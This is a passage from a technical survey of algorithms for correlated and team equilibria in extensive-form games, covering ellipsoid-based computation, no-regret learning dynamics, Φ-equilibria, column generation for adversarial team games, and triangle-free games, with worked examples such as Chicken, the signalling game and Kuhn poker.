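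3. The L averaged inequalities now contradict each other without help from the rest. By duality, there are nonnegative weights α₁, …, α_L, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the L product distributions satisfies every incentive constraint. A small linear program finds them.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one. The mixture is a correlated equilibrium.

The mediator picks one of the L product distributions according to the weights, then draws each player's action independently from it. The algorithm never handles the million probabilities individually, but it needs a fast way to compute expected payoffs when players randomise independently, which exists for many compactly described games.

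### Too many digits

Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, found that the algorithm can fail to find an exact equilibrium. This happens partly because, if a game treats all players alike and the search starts from a symmetric ellipsoid, every candidate and every product distribution is symmetric too.

Chicken shows how restrictive this is. If both drivers yield independently with probability q, the constraint on advice to yield fails when q is above 2/3, and the constraint on advice to dare fails when q is below 2/3. Mixing distributions with different values of q cannot satisfy both constraints, so the search must find q = 2/3 exactly. Stein and colleagues constructed a symmetric three-player game with two actions per player and rational payoffs in which the corresponding probability is irrational,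 so an algorithm that outputs rational mixtures of symmetric product distributions cannot solve it exactly.

The original proof had a gap involving numerical precision. The volume at which the ellipsoid method can safely stop depends on how many digits the inequalities contain, and an averaged inequality can contain more digits than the ones it averages. The collected cuts may therefore still have a solution when the method stops. Stein and colleagues corrected the method for approximate equilibria, and their version runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε) for an error of ε.

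Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, restored exactness by replacing each averaged cut with one of the original inequalities. They start from the same product distribution, under which the inequalities' left sides average to zero. They then fix the players' actions one player at a time, each time choosing an action that keeps the average over the remaining players' draws at zero or above. Such an action always exists because the current average is a weighted average over that player's actions. Once every action is fixed, the left side for the resulting combination is at least zero, so the candidate violates that combination's inequality.

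With y = (1, 1, 1, 1) in Chicken, fixing the row driver at Yield leaves an average of 1/2, and then fixing the column driver at Dare raises it to 3. The cut is 2y₁ + y₄ ≤ −1. No nonnegative y satisfies it, so this one cut is enough to find an equilibrium, in which the mediator always recommends (Yield, Dare).

The repaired algorithm returns a corner of the polytope of correlated equilibria, with exact rational probabilities. In the 20-player game, this equilibrium uses at most 41 of the million combinations. The running time is polynomial, but Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the number of rounds is large. The bound, which they didn't try to optimise, grows like N⁶, where N is the sum of the squares of the players' action counts. In the 20-player game, N is 80 and N⁶ is about 260 billion.

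### The same argument in a tree

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden exclude extensive-form games, but their argument works with exponentially many unknowns as long as the number of incentive constraints is polynomial. An EFCE can be described with polynomially many constraints, because a deviation starts from one recommended move and duality gives a short description of the deviator's best continuation. For an NFCE, the direct formulation has a constraint for every pair of a player's plans, so the dual has exponentially many variables.

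Huang and von Stengel write the EFCE conditions as Az + Bv ≥ 0. Here z lists the probabilities of joint pure plans, and v contains the upper bounds on a deviator's payoff at each later information set. The dual is

Aᵀy ≤ −1, Bᵀy = 0, y ≥ 0.

The equations Bᵀy = 0 are flow constraints that make y a weighted list of deviations, each consisting of a recommended move and a sequence-form strategy to follow in its place. For every such y, some product distribution again makes the average of the inequalities zero. Listing this distribution plan by plan would be unmanageable, but behavioural strategies describe it compactly, and one pass through the tree gives the expected payoffs. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's repair also works here, fixing moves at one information set after another, and produces an exact EFCE that uses only polynomially many joint plans.

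A demand for a good equilibrium breaks the argument. Requiring a total payoff of at least V adds a constraint to the original program and a variable t ≥ 0 to the dual, whose inequalities become

(Aᵀy)_s + t(w_s − V) ≤ −1,

where w_s is the total payoff of joint plan s. The product distribution still makes the first term average to zero, but the second term may be negative. To refute the candidate with y = 0 and a very large t, one must produce a joint plan whose total payoff is at least V. In the clause game, with V set to the payoff of a certain win, that means finding a satisfying assignment.

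### Trigger regret

The ellipsoid approach needs a central computer that knows every player's payoffs, and *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* describes it as unable to scale beyond toy problems. In that paper, Andrea Celli, Alberto Marchesi, Gabriele Farina and Nicola Gatti asked whether players who know only their own payoffs could reach an EFCE by playing repeatedly and adjusting their strategies. Such learning procedures are called uncoupled. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had given a simple one for one-shot games in 2000.

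Regret measures what a learner would have gained by applying some fixed change to all past play. For an EFCE, the changes that matter are the deviations in its definition, known as trigger deviations: obey until the plan recommends move a at information set I, then switch to a continuation β. The trigger regret for (I, a) after T rounds is

R(I, a) = max over β of Σ_t [V_t(β) − V_t(πₜ)],

where the sum covers the rounds in which the player's plan πₜ leads to I and chooses a there. V_t is the player's payoff from I onwards against the plans the others used in round t, weighted by the probabilities of chance moves and counted as zero where the others' plans prevent play from getting there.

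The link to equilibrium takes only a few lines. Suppose a mediator picks one of the T past rounds at random and recommends the joint plan from that round. A player who deviates to β on hearing a at I gains, on average,

(1/T) Σ_t [V_t(β) − V_t(πₜ)] ≤ R(I, a)/T,

with the sum over the same rounds as before. If every trigger regret grows more slowly than T, the possible gain shrinks towards zero and the record of play approaches the set of EFCEs. The players need no mediator while they learn, because the correlation comes from adapting to each other's past play.

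Trigger deviations need the continuation β because some gains require changing more than one move. The lone player who stays out for a payoff of 1, and would choose the bad option after going in, gains nothing by changing either move alone. The trigger deviation "when told to stay out, go in and choose the good option" gains 2 in every round, so the trigger regret after T rounds is 2T.

### Learning to mix deviations

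A player has exponentially many continuations to regret. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Uncoupled No-regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-form Correlated Equilibrium*, handle them with a template that Gordon, Greenwald and Marks had published in 2008. The player learns which deviation to apply, then chooses a strategy that this deviation leaves unchanged. Each round goes as follows:

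1. For every recommended move, a separate learner proposes a continuation. Each of these learners runs counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for poker.
2. Another learner assigns weights to the moves. The result is a weighted mixture φₜ of trigger deviations.
3. The player computes a sequence-form strategy qₜ with φₜ(qₜ) = qₜ, draws a pure plan from it and plays.
4. The player observes the others' plans and tells each learner how well its proposal would have done.

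Let ℓₜ(q) be the payoff of strategy q in round t. The learners' regret for not having always proposed a deviation φ is

Σ_t [ℓₜ(φ(qₜ)) − ℓₜ(φₜ(qₜ))] = Σ_t [ℓₜ(φ(qₜ)) − ℓₜ(qₜ)],

because φₜ(qₜ) = qₜ. The right side is the player's own regret for not having applied φ. If the learners do well at choosing deviations, the player has little reason to deviate.

Trigger deviations are linear in the sequence form, so the fixed point is easy to compute from the top of the tree down. In an example from the paper, given here with simpler labels, a player chooses left or right, and after right chooses up or down. The mixture of deviations puts weight 1/2 on "when told left, go right and then up", 1/3 on "when told right, go left", and the remaining 1/6 on a deviation that changes only a later choice after left.

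At the first information set, the probability that leaves left must equal the probability that enters it, so ½ x_left = ⅓ x_right. This gives x_left = 2/5 and x_right = 3/5. After right, the first deviation adds ½ · 2/5 = 1/5 to up, while the second removes a third of the probability on each action. So x_up = 1/5 + ⅔ x_up, which gives 3/5, and x_down = ⅔ x_down, which gives 0. Each information set requires only the stationary distribution of a matrix with one row per action. Huang and von Stengel's product distributions rely on the same kind of balance.

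Farina, Celli and colleagues prove that after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the record of play is an EFCE up to an error of

D · (2H + 4√(H log(n/δ))) / √T,

where H is the number of nodes in the tree, n the number of players and D the range of the payoffs. This is a worst-case guarantee and a loose one. For the two-player 20-card game with 2,801 nodes and payoffs between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 360 billion rounds.

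The theorem also assumes that players see each other's complete plans after every round, including moves at information sets that play never reached. Farina, Celli and colleagues left open the case in which players see only what happened during play.

### Experiments and faster rates

The 2020 conference paper used a different algorithm, internal counterfactual regret minimisation (ICFR), and proved that it converges in the limit, but without a rate. ICFR builds each plan from the top down. If the moves chosen so far allow play to reach an information set, a learner that compares each action with each alternative picks the move there. Otherwise a simpler learner picks it, with a separate copy for each earlier move that could have made the information set unreachable.

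Celli, Marchesi and colleagues tested ICFR on two kinds of poker, Goofspiel and Battleship, for up to 10,000 rounds with 50 random seeds per game. The error fell roughly as 1/T, much faster than the 1/√T rate guaranteed by the later theorem, which covers a different algorithm. Battleship converged more slowly, which they attribute to equilibria that mix many joint plans.

They also compared ICFR with earlier methods on Leduc poker, a small game with two betting rounds. On a version with 1,200 information sets, the earlier methods could not get within 0.1 of even an NFCCE in 24 hours. ICFR reached that accuracy in about nine hours on a version with more than 9,000. Games of this size were still demanding, since the machine had 64 cores and 512 GB of memory.

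Two papers in 2022 then proved rates closer to those seen in experiments. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* proved an error of order T^(−3/4) after T rounds when all players use its algorithm. The key step shows that the fixed points change little when the mixture of deviations changes little, which makes the players more predictable to each other. Later that year, *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games* improved the rate to log T / T. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, an error of one millionth takes a trillion rounds at the original rate, 100 million at T^(−3/4) and about 17 million at log T / T.

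### Deviations that borrow other advice

In the job application example, an EFCE does not protect against a weak applicant who copies the strong type's letter. This deviation is also linear in the sequence form, because it copies the strong type's probabilities into the weak type's entries. In *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, Farina and Pipis (2023) asked whether players could guard against every linear map from strategies to strategies.

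The resulting linear correlated equilibria lie strictly between NFCE and EFCE. In the job application, the company never hires in any of them. Let P_s and P_w be the probabilities that the company accepts a strong and a weak applicant. A weak applicant could copy the strong type's letter, so P_w ≥ P_s. For the company to obey advice to accept, the applicant must be strong with probability at least 3/5, so P_s ≥ 1.5 P_w. Both probabilities must therefore be zero, and the total payoff is 6, as under NFCE, compared with 10 in the best EFCE.

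*Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria* (2023) explains linear deviations in terms of a player's exchanges with a mediator. In the job application example, the weak applicant in effect claims to be strong, hears the advice meant for strong applicants, and then acts on it.

A linear deviation for a player with 41 sequences is a 41 × 41 matrix. Farina and Pipis proved that the matrices that map every strategy to a valid strategy form a polytope with polynomially many inequalities, so the method used for trigger deviations still works. In each round, a learner chooses a matrix from this polytope and a linear program finds a strategy that the matrix leaves unchanged, which takes polynomial time.

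Farina and Pipis conjectured that a central algorithm could also find a linear correlated equilibrium, and confirmed it a year later in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024). The paper generalises the ellipsoid against hope algorithm to zero-sum games in which one player's strategy set has exponentially many dimensions. The generalised algorithm computes exact linear correlated equilibria in polynomial time, with any number of players.

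In *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024), Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues extended both the learning and the centralized computation of linear correlated equilibria to games with general convex strategy sets. In such games, checking whether a linear map always produces a valid strategy can be intractable. Their method instead takes a proposed map and finds either a strategy that the map leaves unchanged or evidence that the map is invalid. The algorithm can continue with either result.

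### Beyond linear deviations

The company in the job application has a deviation that no linear map can express: "if the plan accepts both letters, reject both". Whether the plan accepts both is a product of two entries, one for each letter. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, cover such cases by first expanding a strategy x into a longer list of features m(x), such as all products of two entries. They then allow every deviation of the form

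φ(x) = K · m(x) + c

that turns strategies into strategies, where K is a matrix and c a vector. If x has d entries and m(x) has k′, the set of deviations has dimension at most k = k′d + d.

Nonlinear deviations create a new difficulty because their fixed points may be hard to find. A lottery over strategies can replace the fixed point if the deviation φ leaves the lottery's average almost unchanged. Only the average matters because payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy. Such a lottery can be built by starting with any strategy, applying φ repeatedly to get a list of L strategies, and picking one uniformly at random. Applying φ to every strategy in the list shifts the list by one place, so the average changes only by the difference between the strategy added at the end and the one dropped from the start, divided by L.

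Zhang and colleagues show that learners can reduce the error to ε in a number of rounds polynomial in k and 1/ε. A central algorithm runs in time polynomial in k and log(1/ε), so its running time grows only slowly as ε shrinks. They also prove that learning takes at least as many rounds as the smaller of √k/4 and a quantity exponential in ε^(−1/6). Learners therefore cannot avoid some dependence on the dimension at high accuracy. Whether a similar limit applies to central algorithms is left open.

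The dimension k grows quickly with the degree of the products. For a player with 20 cards and 41 sequences, products of up to two entries give a k of about 35,000. Products of 20 entries can single out any plan, so they can express every deviation in the definition of NFCE. But there are more than a million plans, and k exceeds 40 million. A guarantee polynomial in k doesn't help at that size, so finding one NFCE requires other methods.

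### Which equilibrium comes out

None of these algorithms lets the user specify the quality of the equilibrium. In Chicken, the repaired ellipsoid method stopped at (Yield, Dare), which has a total payoff of 9, while the best correlated equilibrium has 10.5. Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest choosing cuts at combinations with high total payoffs when several cuts are available, but only as a heuristic.

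Learning algorithms give no more control over which equilibrium they find. Celli, Marchesi and colleagues ran ICFR with 100 random seeds on two-player Goofspiel with a known order of prizes, and different seeds led to different payoffs. They describe the total payoffs as "not too far" from the best possible, which is encouraging, but the result comes from a single game.

In the clause game with the clauses "x or y" and "not x or y", the players can get stuck in a Nash equilibrium that wins half the time, although another equilibrium wins every time. Neither player has any trigger regret in the first equilibrium, however long they keep playing it, so the record of their play is an exact EFCE.

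## 1997 to 2023: team equilibria and column generation

Players in the clause game who learn separately can get stuck at half the payoff they could reach together. A team avoids this by agreeing on a plan before play. Against an opponent, though, a single plan is rarely enough, because the opponent will exploit it if they can predict it. The team has to randomise, and its payoff depends on whether the members can share the randomness.

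In an adversarial team game, all members of the team receive the same payoff, and the opponent loses the team's total winnings. Examples of such teams are the two defenders in bridge and two poker players who collude against a third. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studied one-shot games of this kind, and *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) extended this work to game trees.

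### Sharing a coin, or sharing what one sees

In a team maxmin equilibrium (TME), every teammate randomises independently. The team chooses the combination of strategies that gives it the highest expected payoff against an opponent who knows these strategies and plays a best response. With one opponent, the TME is also the Nash equilibrium that is best for the team.

In a team maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor), the teammates draw a joint pure plan before play. The opponent knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, pictures the team writing several joint plans, putting them in envelopes and picking one at random just before the game. If both teammates can see the same clock, they can pick the same envelope without meeting by using the time to seed a random number generator.

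Celli and Gatti also consider teammates who can talk during the game through a mediator, who hears what each observes and tells each what to do. Such a team acts as a single player with perfect recall. They rebuild the game tree so that all teammates share their information, then solve the new game in polynomial time with the sequence-form linear program. More communication never lowers the team's payoff, so the payoff with a mediator is at least as high as in a TMECor, which is at least as high as in a TME.

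These definitions need no incentive constraints within the team because teammates have identical payoffs. When teammates' payoffs differ, as in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025), the team cannot be treated as one player.

### A shared coin as a secret code

Carminati and colleagues use a small signalling game to show the value of a shared coin. Chance draws a bit that only the first teammate, the sender, sees. The sender then announces a bit to everyone, truthfully or not. The second teammate and the opponent each guess the original bit without seeing the other's guess. The team wins 1 if the second teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

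Suppose the teammates randomise independently. After hearing the announcement, let p be the probability that the original bit is 1, and g the probability that the teammate guesses 1. The opponent knows both numbers. If the opponent guesses 0, the team wins with probability pg. If the opponent guesses 1, the team wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − g). The product of these two probabilities is

p(1 − p) · g(1 − g) ≤ 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16,

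so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. The opponent can therefore hold the team to a winning probability of 1/4 after any announcement, which is an expected payoff of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The team can reach this value by announcing nothing useful and guessing at random.

Now suppose the teammates toss a coin together before the game. If it lands heads, the sender announces the true bit and the teammate repeats it. If it lands tails, the sender announces the opposite bit and the teammate reverses it. The teammate is always right, while the opponent, who doesn't know how the coin landed, learns nothing from the announcement and is right half the time. The team's expected payoff is 0, which is the highest possible because an opponent who guesses at random is right half the time against any team.

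The coin works as an encryption key for the public announcement. Talking privately during play would not improve the result, because the best payoff would still be 0. But the coin is this useful only because there is a public announcement to encrypt. Teammates with a joint plan know how their partner will react to each observation, but they need some channel during play to learn what the partner observed.

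### A curved surface and its convex hull

Farina describes a game with three pennies that is equivalent to the penalty shoot-out. Each of the three players secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 from the opponent if all three match.

The teammates can produce four combinations, so the probabilities of these combinations form a point in a tetrahedron. If the teammates choose independently, the probabilities must satisfy

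p(HH) · p(TT) = p(HT) · p(TH).

This equation describes a curved surface in the tetrahedron. "Always heads, heads" and "always tails, tails" are both on the surface, but their midpoint is not, because there the left side of the equation is 1/4 and the right side is 0. The set of independent strategies is therefore not convex. With a shared coin, the team can reach the midpoint and every other point of the tetrahedron.

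*Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) describes a team's strategy by a vector of its contributions to the probability of reaching each leaf. When the teammates draw a joint plan, the achievable vectors form a polytope whose corners come from the pure plans. Farina and colleagues prove that this polytope is the convex hull of the vectors the teammates can achieve by randomising independently.

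Whether it matters who commits first depends on convexity. As in the shoot-out, independent teammates who commit first can guarantee only 1/4. If the opponent commits first, the team can win at least 1/2, because both teammates can show whichever side the opponent is more likely to show. With a shared coin, the team gets 1/2 in either order.

The pennies game also has bad Nash equilibria. If both teammates show heads and the opponent shows tails, the team wins nothing, and neither teammate can change that alone. The difference in difficulty between finding any equilibrium and finding the best one is as large in one-shot games as it is for mediators in trees. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) credits a 2023 paper with an algorithm that finds some approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-shot team game in time polynomial in the game's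 size and in 1/ε. The TME, by contrast, is NP-hard to compute even in one-shot games.

A TMECor of a one-shot game is easy to compute with a linear program over the table of joint actions. In a game tree, the problem is NP-hard even with two teammates, as the clause game shows. Celli and Gatti point out that it is also NP-hard with many teammates who have one information set each.

### What teams lose without correlation

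Celli and Gatti compare the concepts by scaling the team's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and taking ratios. The worst case for independent teammates is a larger version of the pennies game, in which n players, including the opponent, have m options each and the team wins 1 if everybody picks the same option. A correlated team wins with probability 1/m and an independent one with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio is mⁿ⁻², or 256 with ten players and two options. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, had proved that no one-shot game with n players and m options each has a larger ratio.

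The corresponding tree has mⁿ leaves. With two options per player, the ratio is a quarter of the number of leaves, so the loss can grow linearly with the size of the game.

When there is no public channel, communication during play can be worth much more than a shared coin. Suppose the opponent picks one of m options, one teammate sees it, and the other must name it. The team always wins if the teammates can communicate during play, but wins with probability 1/m if they can only use a shared coin to choose a joint plan beforehand. The tree has m² leaves, so the ratio of the two winning probabilities, m, is the square root of the number of leaves.

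Typical losses seem to be much smaller. Celli and Gatti generated random three-player games with two actions per node and random payoffs. In games with 2,048 leaves, communicating during play could give a team up to 45 times the payoff of a joint plan, but on average it gave less than twice as much. This is probably because the worst-case games reward teammates only for an exact match, which random payoffs rarely do.

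The results for poker are less clear. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, An and Černý, 2020) compared the two equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker, a game with one card per player and one round of betting. With a deck of 12 cards, the team lost 0.055 per game without correlation and 0.014 with it, a reduction of 74%. For decks of 8 to 12 cards, correlation reduced the loss by between 59% and 77%.

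These percentages are large partly because the losses are close to zero. The team's best and worst possible results differ by 6, and Zhang and colleagues allowed an error of 1% of that range, or 0.06, when they approximated the TME. The gap of 0.041 is smaller than that error, as are the gaps for the other four decks, so the best independent strategies may be closer to the correlated ones than the percentages suggest.

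The team's result also depends on the order of play. In Kuhn poker with seven cards, Farina and colleagues estimated that a coordinated team wins 0.059 per game if the opponent acts first and 0.029 if the opponent acts second, but loses 0.026 if the opponent acts last.

### Column generation

In 12-card Kuhn poker, each player has 48 information sets with two actions at each, so two teammates have 2⁹⁶ joint plans, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A linear program for the TMECor needs one variable for each joint plan, but only about one constraint for each of the opponent's 97 sequences. A linear program with few constraints has an optimal solution with few nonzero variables. Celli and Gatti use this to prove that some TMECor mixes no more joint plans than the opponent has sequences, which is at most 97 plans here, but finding those plans is difficult.

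Column generation, a standard method for linear programs with too many variables, builds up the list of plans as it goes:

1. Start with any joint plan.
2. Solve the linear program that uses only the plans found so far. Its solution is the team's best lottery over these plans, and its dual gives the opponent's best strategy against them.
3. Find the team's best joint plan against that strategy, among all the plans that exist.
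4. If this plan earns more than the current lottery, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The signalling game has 16 joint plans. If the list starts with only "announce the true bit, repeat it", the opponent's best strategy is to repeat the announcement too, so the team always loses and the linear program has value −1. The team's best reply is "announce the opposite, reverse it", which always wins against an opponent who repeats. With both plans on the list, the team does best by choosing between them with a fair coin toss, and the value is 0. No plan earns more than 0 against the opponent's new strategy, so the algorithm stops with only two of the 16 plans on the list.

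In every round, the value of the linear program is a lower bound on what the team can guarantee, and the payoff of the best reply is an upper bound. In the example, the bounds are −1 and 1 in the first round, and both are 0 in the second. If the algorithm stops early, the current lottery guarantees the team less than the best one by at most the gap between the bounds.

### Where the time goes

The linear programs are small. In 12-card Kuhn poker, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues stopped after 52 rounds with a lottery over ten plans. Almost all the computing time goes to finding the team's best reply. Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, it can be treated as chance, and the team faces a cooperative game like the clause game. Every round therefore requires solving an NP-hard problem.

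Approximate replies are hard to find too. Celli and Gatti chain h copies of the clause game by attaching a new copy to every winning leaf of the previous one, so the team must win h times in a row. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than (7/8)^h of the best payoff, which is about 26% for ten copies.

They compute the best reply with an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each teammate has the usual sequence-form numbers. Each leaf also has a variable that must be 0 or 1, and it can be 1 only if every teammate's plan allows play to reach that leaf. If this variable could be a fraction, the program would overestimate what the team can do, and in the four-clause game it would again wrongly give the team a certain win.

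A solver handles the whole-number condition by branching. It creates two versions of the program, one with a chosen variable fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and solves each with fractions allowed in the remaining variables. If a version's value is no better than that of a plan already found, the solver discards that version. Otherwise it branches again. This can take exponentially many steps, so it helps to have few whole-number variables and a program whose optimal value rises only slightly when fractions are allowed.

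With this method, Celli and Gatti solved random three-player games with more than 2,000 leaves within an hour. They solved games with more than 16,000 leaves in the same time when the team could communicate during play. Writing out the full table of joint plans failed on trees only six moves deep, some of which needed over 70 GB of memory.

### Fewer whole numbers, tighter programs

Farina and colleagues reduced the number of 0-or-1 variables. If one teammate's plan is fixed, that player's moves are like chance moves, and an ordinary linear program can find the other teammate's best reply. Only one teammate's plan therefore needs 0-or-1 variables, with one per sequence instead of one per leaf. In 12-card Kuhn poker, this reduces their number from 17,160 to 97.

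They also replaced column generation with fictitious team-play, in which each side repeatedly chooses a best reply to the other's average play so far. They stopped every search for a best reply after 15 seconds and used the best plan found by then. Column generation loses its guarantee under this time limit, because it should stop only when no better reply exists, and an unfinished search can't establish that. The convergence proof for fictitious play also assumes true best replies, but the algorithm can still continue after a poor one.

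In Kuhn poker with seven cards, fictitious team-play came within 0.5% of the payoff range in 24 minutes, while column generation took 2 hours and 50 minutes to find an exact solution. With four cards, column generation was faster, taking 9 seconds while fictitious team-play took 72. In Leduc poker with three ranks, column generation ran out of memory at 40 GB. Fictitious team-play came within 1% in about an hour and a half, but did not reach 0.5% in 24 hours.

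Zhang and colleagues returned to column generation and gave it a better integer program. They use one variable w for each product of the teammates' numbers. With two teammates, let r₁ be a number between 0 and 1 from the first teammate's strategy and r₂ a number from the second's plan, which must be 0 or 1. The constraints

0 ≤ w ≤ r₂ and 0 ≤ r₁ − w ≤ 1 − r₂

then make w equal to r₁ · r₂. If r₂ is 1, the second pair of inequalities forces w = r₁, and if r₂ is 0, the first pair forces w = 0.

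During branching, r₂ may be a fraction, and w can then differ from the product. If two teammates each choose heads or tails with probability 1/2, the constraints allow w = 1/2 for all four combinations, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by applying each teammate's flow constraints to the products as well. The values of w for "heads, heads" and "heads, tails" must then add up to the first teammate's probability of heads.

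They compared the three integer programs inside column generation, on a machine with six cores and 32 GB of memory:

| Game | Leaves | Sequences per player | Celli and Gatti | Farina and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 312 | 33 | 6.8 s | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Kuhn, 6 cards | 1,560 | 49 | Over 5 h | 12 s | 2 s |
| Kuhn, 8 cards | 4,368 | 65 | – | 210 s | 4 s |
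| Kuhn, 10 cards | 9,360 | 81 | – | 3,541 s | 5 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 17,160 | 97 | – | Over 5 h | 10 s |
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 249,480 | 457 | – | – | 82 min |

The flow constraints on products account for most of the improvement. Without them, the new program took 10,530 seconds on the ten-card game, three times as long as the 2018 program. Letting one teammate randomise within each plan on the list made much less difference, saving about a quarter of the time in Leduc poker. This randomisation creates infinitely many possible plans, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm still stops after finitely many rounds. The algorithm also works for larger teams, and took 2.6 hours on a four-player Kuhn game with almost 100,000 leaves.

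Run times from different papers are only roughly comparable. On six-card Kuhn poker, Farina and colleagues reported 25 minutes for column generation that could call their own integer program. Zhang and colleagues reported 12 seconds with the same program, but they used a different solver and had the opponent act last instead of second.

For a team of two, the new constraints are the flow constraints that von Stengel and Forges placed on correlation plans in 2008. In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, Farina, Celli and colleagues started from those correlation plans and developed a similar column-generation algorithm at the same time. Their algorithm was about a thousand times faster than earlier methods and often needed only a handful of plans, each of which allowed one teammate to randomise.

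### Learned best replies

Integer programming needs the whole game tree in memory, which rules out large games. Zhang and colleagues suggested finding replies with reinforcement learning, in which players improve by trial and error. Team-PSRO (2023) keeps the outer loop of column generation but trains the teammates together by reinforcement learning to find a joint reply, and aims for an approximate TMECor. Work on learning in team games has since moved on to other goals, such as the minimax-regret equilibria of *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), for teams that face asymmetric information.

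Using learning to find the best reply loses the upper bound on its value. If training produces a reply that earns r, the best reply earns at least r but may earn much more. When training finds no improvement, the team may have reached an equilibrium or the training may have failed, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

The first round of the signalling game shows how training teammates one at a time can fail. The sender announces the true bit, and both the teammate and the opponent repeat it. If only the sender changes strategy, the teammate and the opponent still make the same guess, so the team loses. If only the teammate changes, the opponent is still always right, so the team loses again. The team can win only if both change at once. Teammates who take turns improving their own strategies would therefore find no improvement and stop at −1, although the game is worth 0 to them.

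The lower bound is easier to keep, at least in principle. It requires the opponent's best response to the team's lottery, which a single opponent with perfect recall can compute in one pass through the tree. If the game is too large for such a pass, the opponent's response must also be learned, and a weak response makes the team's lottery look better than it is.

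## 2020 and 2021: games in which the polytope has a short description again

A team needs an integer program to find its best reply because the flow constraints of von Stengel and Forges allow combinations of moves that no joint plan can produce. The same problem can arise when a mediator looks for the best EFCE in a game with chance moves. In 2020, Farina and Sandholm gave a condition on the game tree under which the flow constraints describe the correlation polytope exactly. Many games with chance moves satisfy this condition, and it can be checked in polynomial time. In these games, the linear programs for the best EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE work unchanged and take polynomial time.

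### Triangle-free games

Let I and I′ be two different information sets that player 1 reaches after the same sequence of their own moves, and let J and J′ be two such sets for player 2. A game is triangle-free if no choice of these four sets has I connected to J, I′ to J′, and I to J′. Because the labels are interchangeable, at most two of the four possible connections between player 1's sets and player 2's sets exist for any such choice.

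The XOR game fails this test. Chance deals the two bits independently, so both of player 1's information sets are connected to both of player 2's. The job application also fails because either type of applicant can send either letter, and the 20-card game fails because any two cards can occur together.

Games with public chance moves, which both players observe, always satisfy this condition. Suppose chance tosses a coin in view of both players. I and J can be the players' information sets after heads, and I′ and J′ those after tails. I is then connected to J, and I′ to J′, but no path goes through both I and J′, since the coin cannot land both ways.

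The general proof considers a path through I and J, another through I′ and J′, and the node where they separate. None of the four sets can lie at or before this node. Otherwise one of a player's two sets would come before the other on a single path, and the player's sequences at the two sets would differ. A player's sequences would also differ if that player moved at the node, so it must be a chance node. If both players see its outcome, player 1 at I has seen one outcome and player 2 at J′ has seen another, so no path goes through both I and J′.

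Some games with private chance moves are also triangle-free. In the small poker game from the 1990s section, only player 1 sees the card, but player 2 has a single information set, so there is no pair J and J′ to choose. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar game by reordering its tree. Player 2 learns nothing about the card before moving, so player 2's move can be placed before the deal. Only player 1, who sees the card, then acts after the deal.

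Triangle-freeness is sufficient but not necessary. If the XOR game is changed so that chance never deals x = 1 together with y = 0, three connections remain, so the game is not triangle-free. But the mediator can fill the envelopes in the order a₁, b₁, a₀, b₀, and each envelope after the first has to match only the one before it. Every table that satisfies the flow constraints is therefore still a correlation plan.

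### Building the polytope piece by piece

The exactness proof extends the top-down construction that Farina and colleagues had introduced in 2019 for games without chance moves. The operation behind it is called scaled extension. Let X be a set of partly filled tables, Y a set of possible new entries, and h a linear function that computes a nonnegative number from a table. The scaled extension is

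X ◁ʰ Y = {(x, y) : x ∈ X, y ∈ h(x) · Y}.

Each table x gains new entries from a copy of Y scaled by h(x). Two versions of this operation are enough. In a split, h returns one entry of x and Y contains all probability distributions over the actions at an information set, so the operation divides that entry among the actions. In a sum, h adds up several entries and Y contains only the number 1, so the total becomes a new entry.

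In the poker game, the table has 15 entries, and the following order works:

1. Set ξ(∅, ∅) = 1.
2. Split this entry between player 2's actions, call and fold.
3. Split ξ(∅, call) between betting and checking with the high card, and split it again for the low card. Do the same with ξ(∅, fold).
4. Obtain player 1's own probabilities by adding. For example, ξ(bet high, ∅) = ξ(bet high, call) + ξ(bet high, fold).

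These steps do not enforce the constraints that the probabilities of betting and checking with each card sum to 1. The constraints hold anyway, because for each card the entries from step 3 add up to ξ(∅, call) + ξ(∅, fold).

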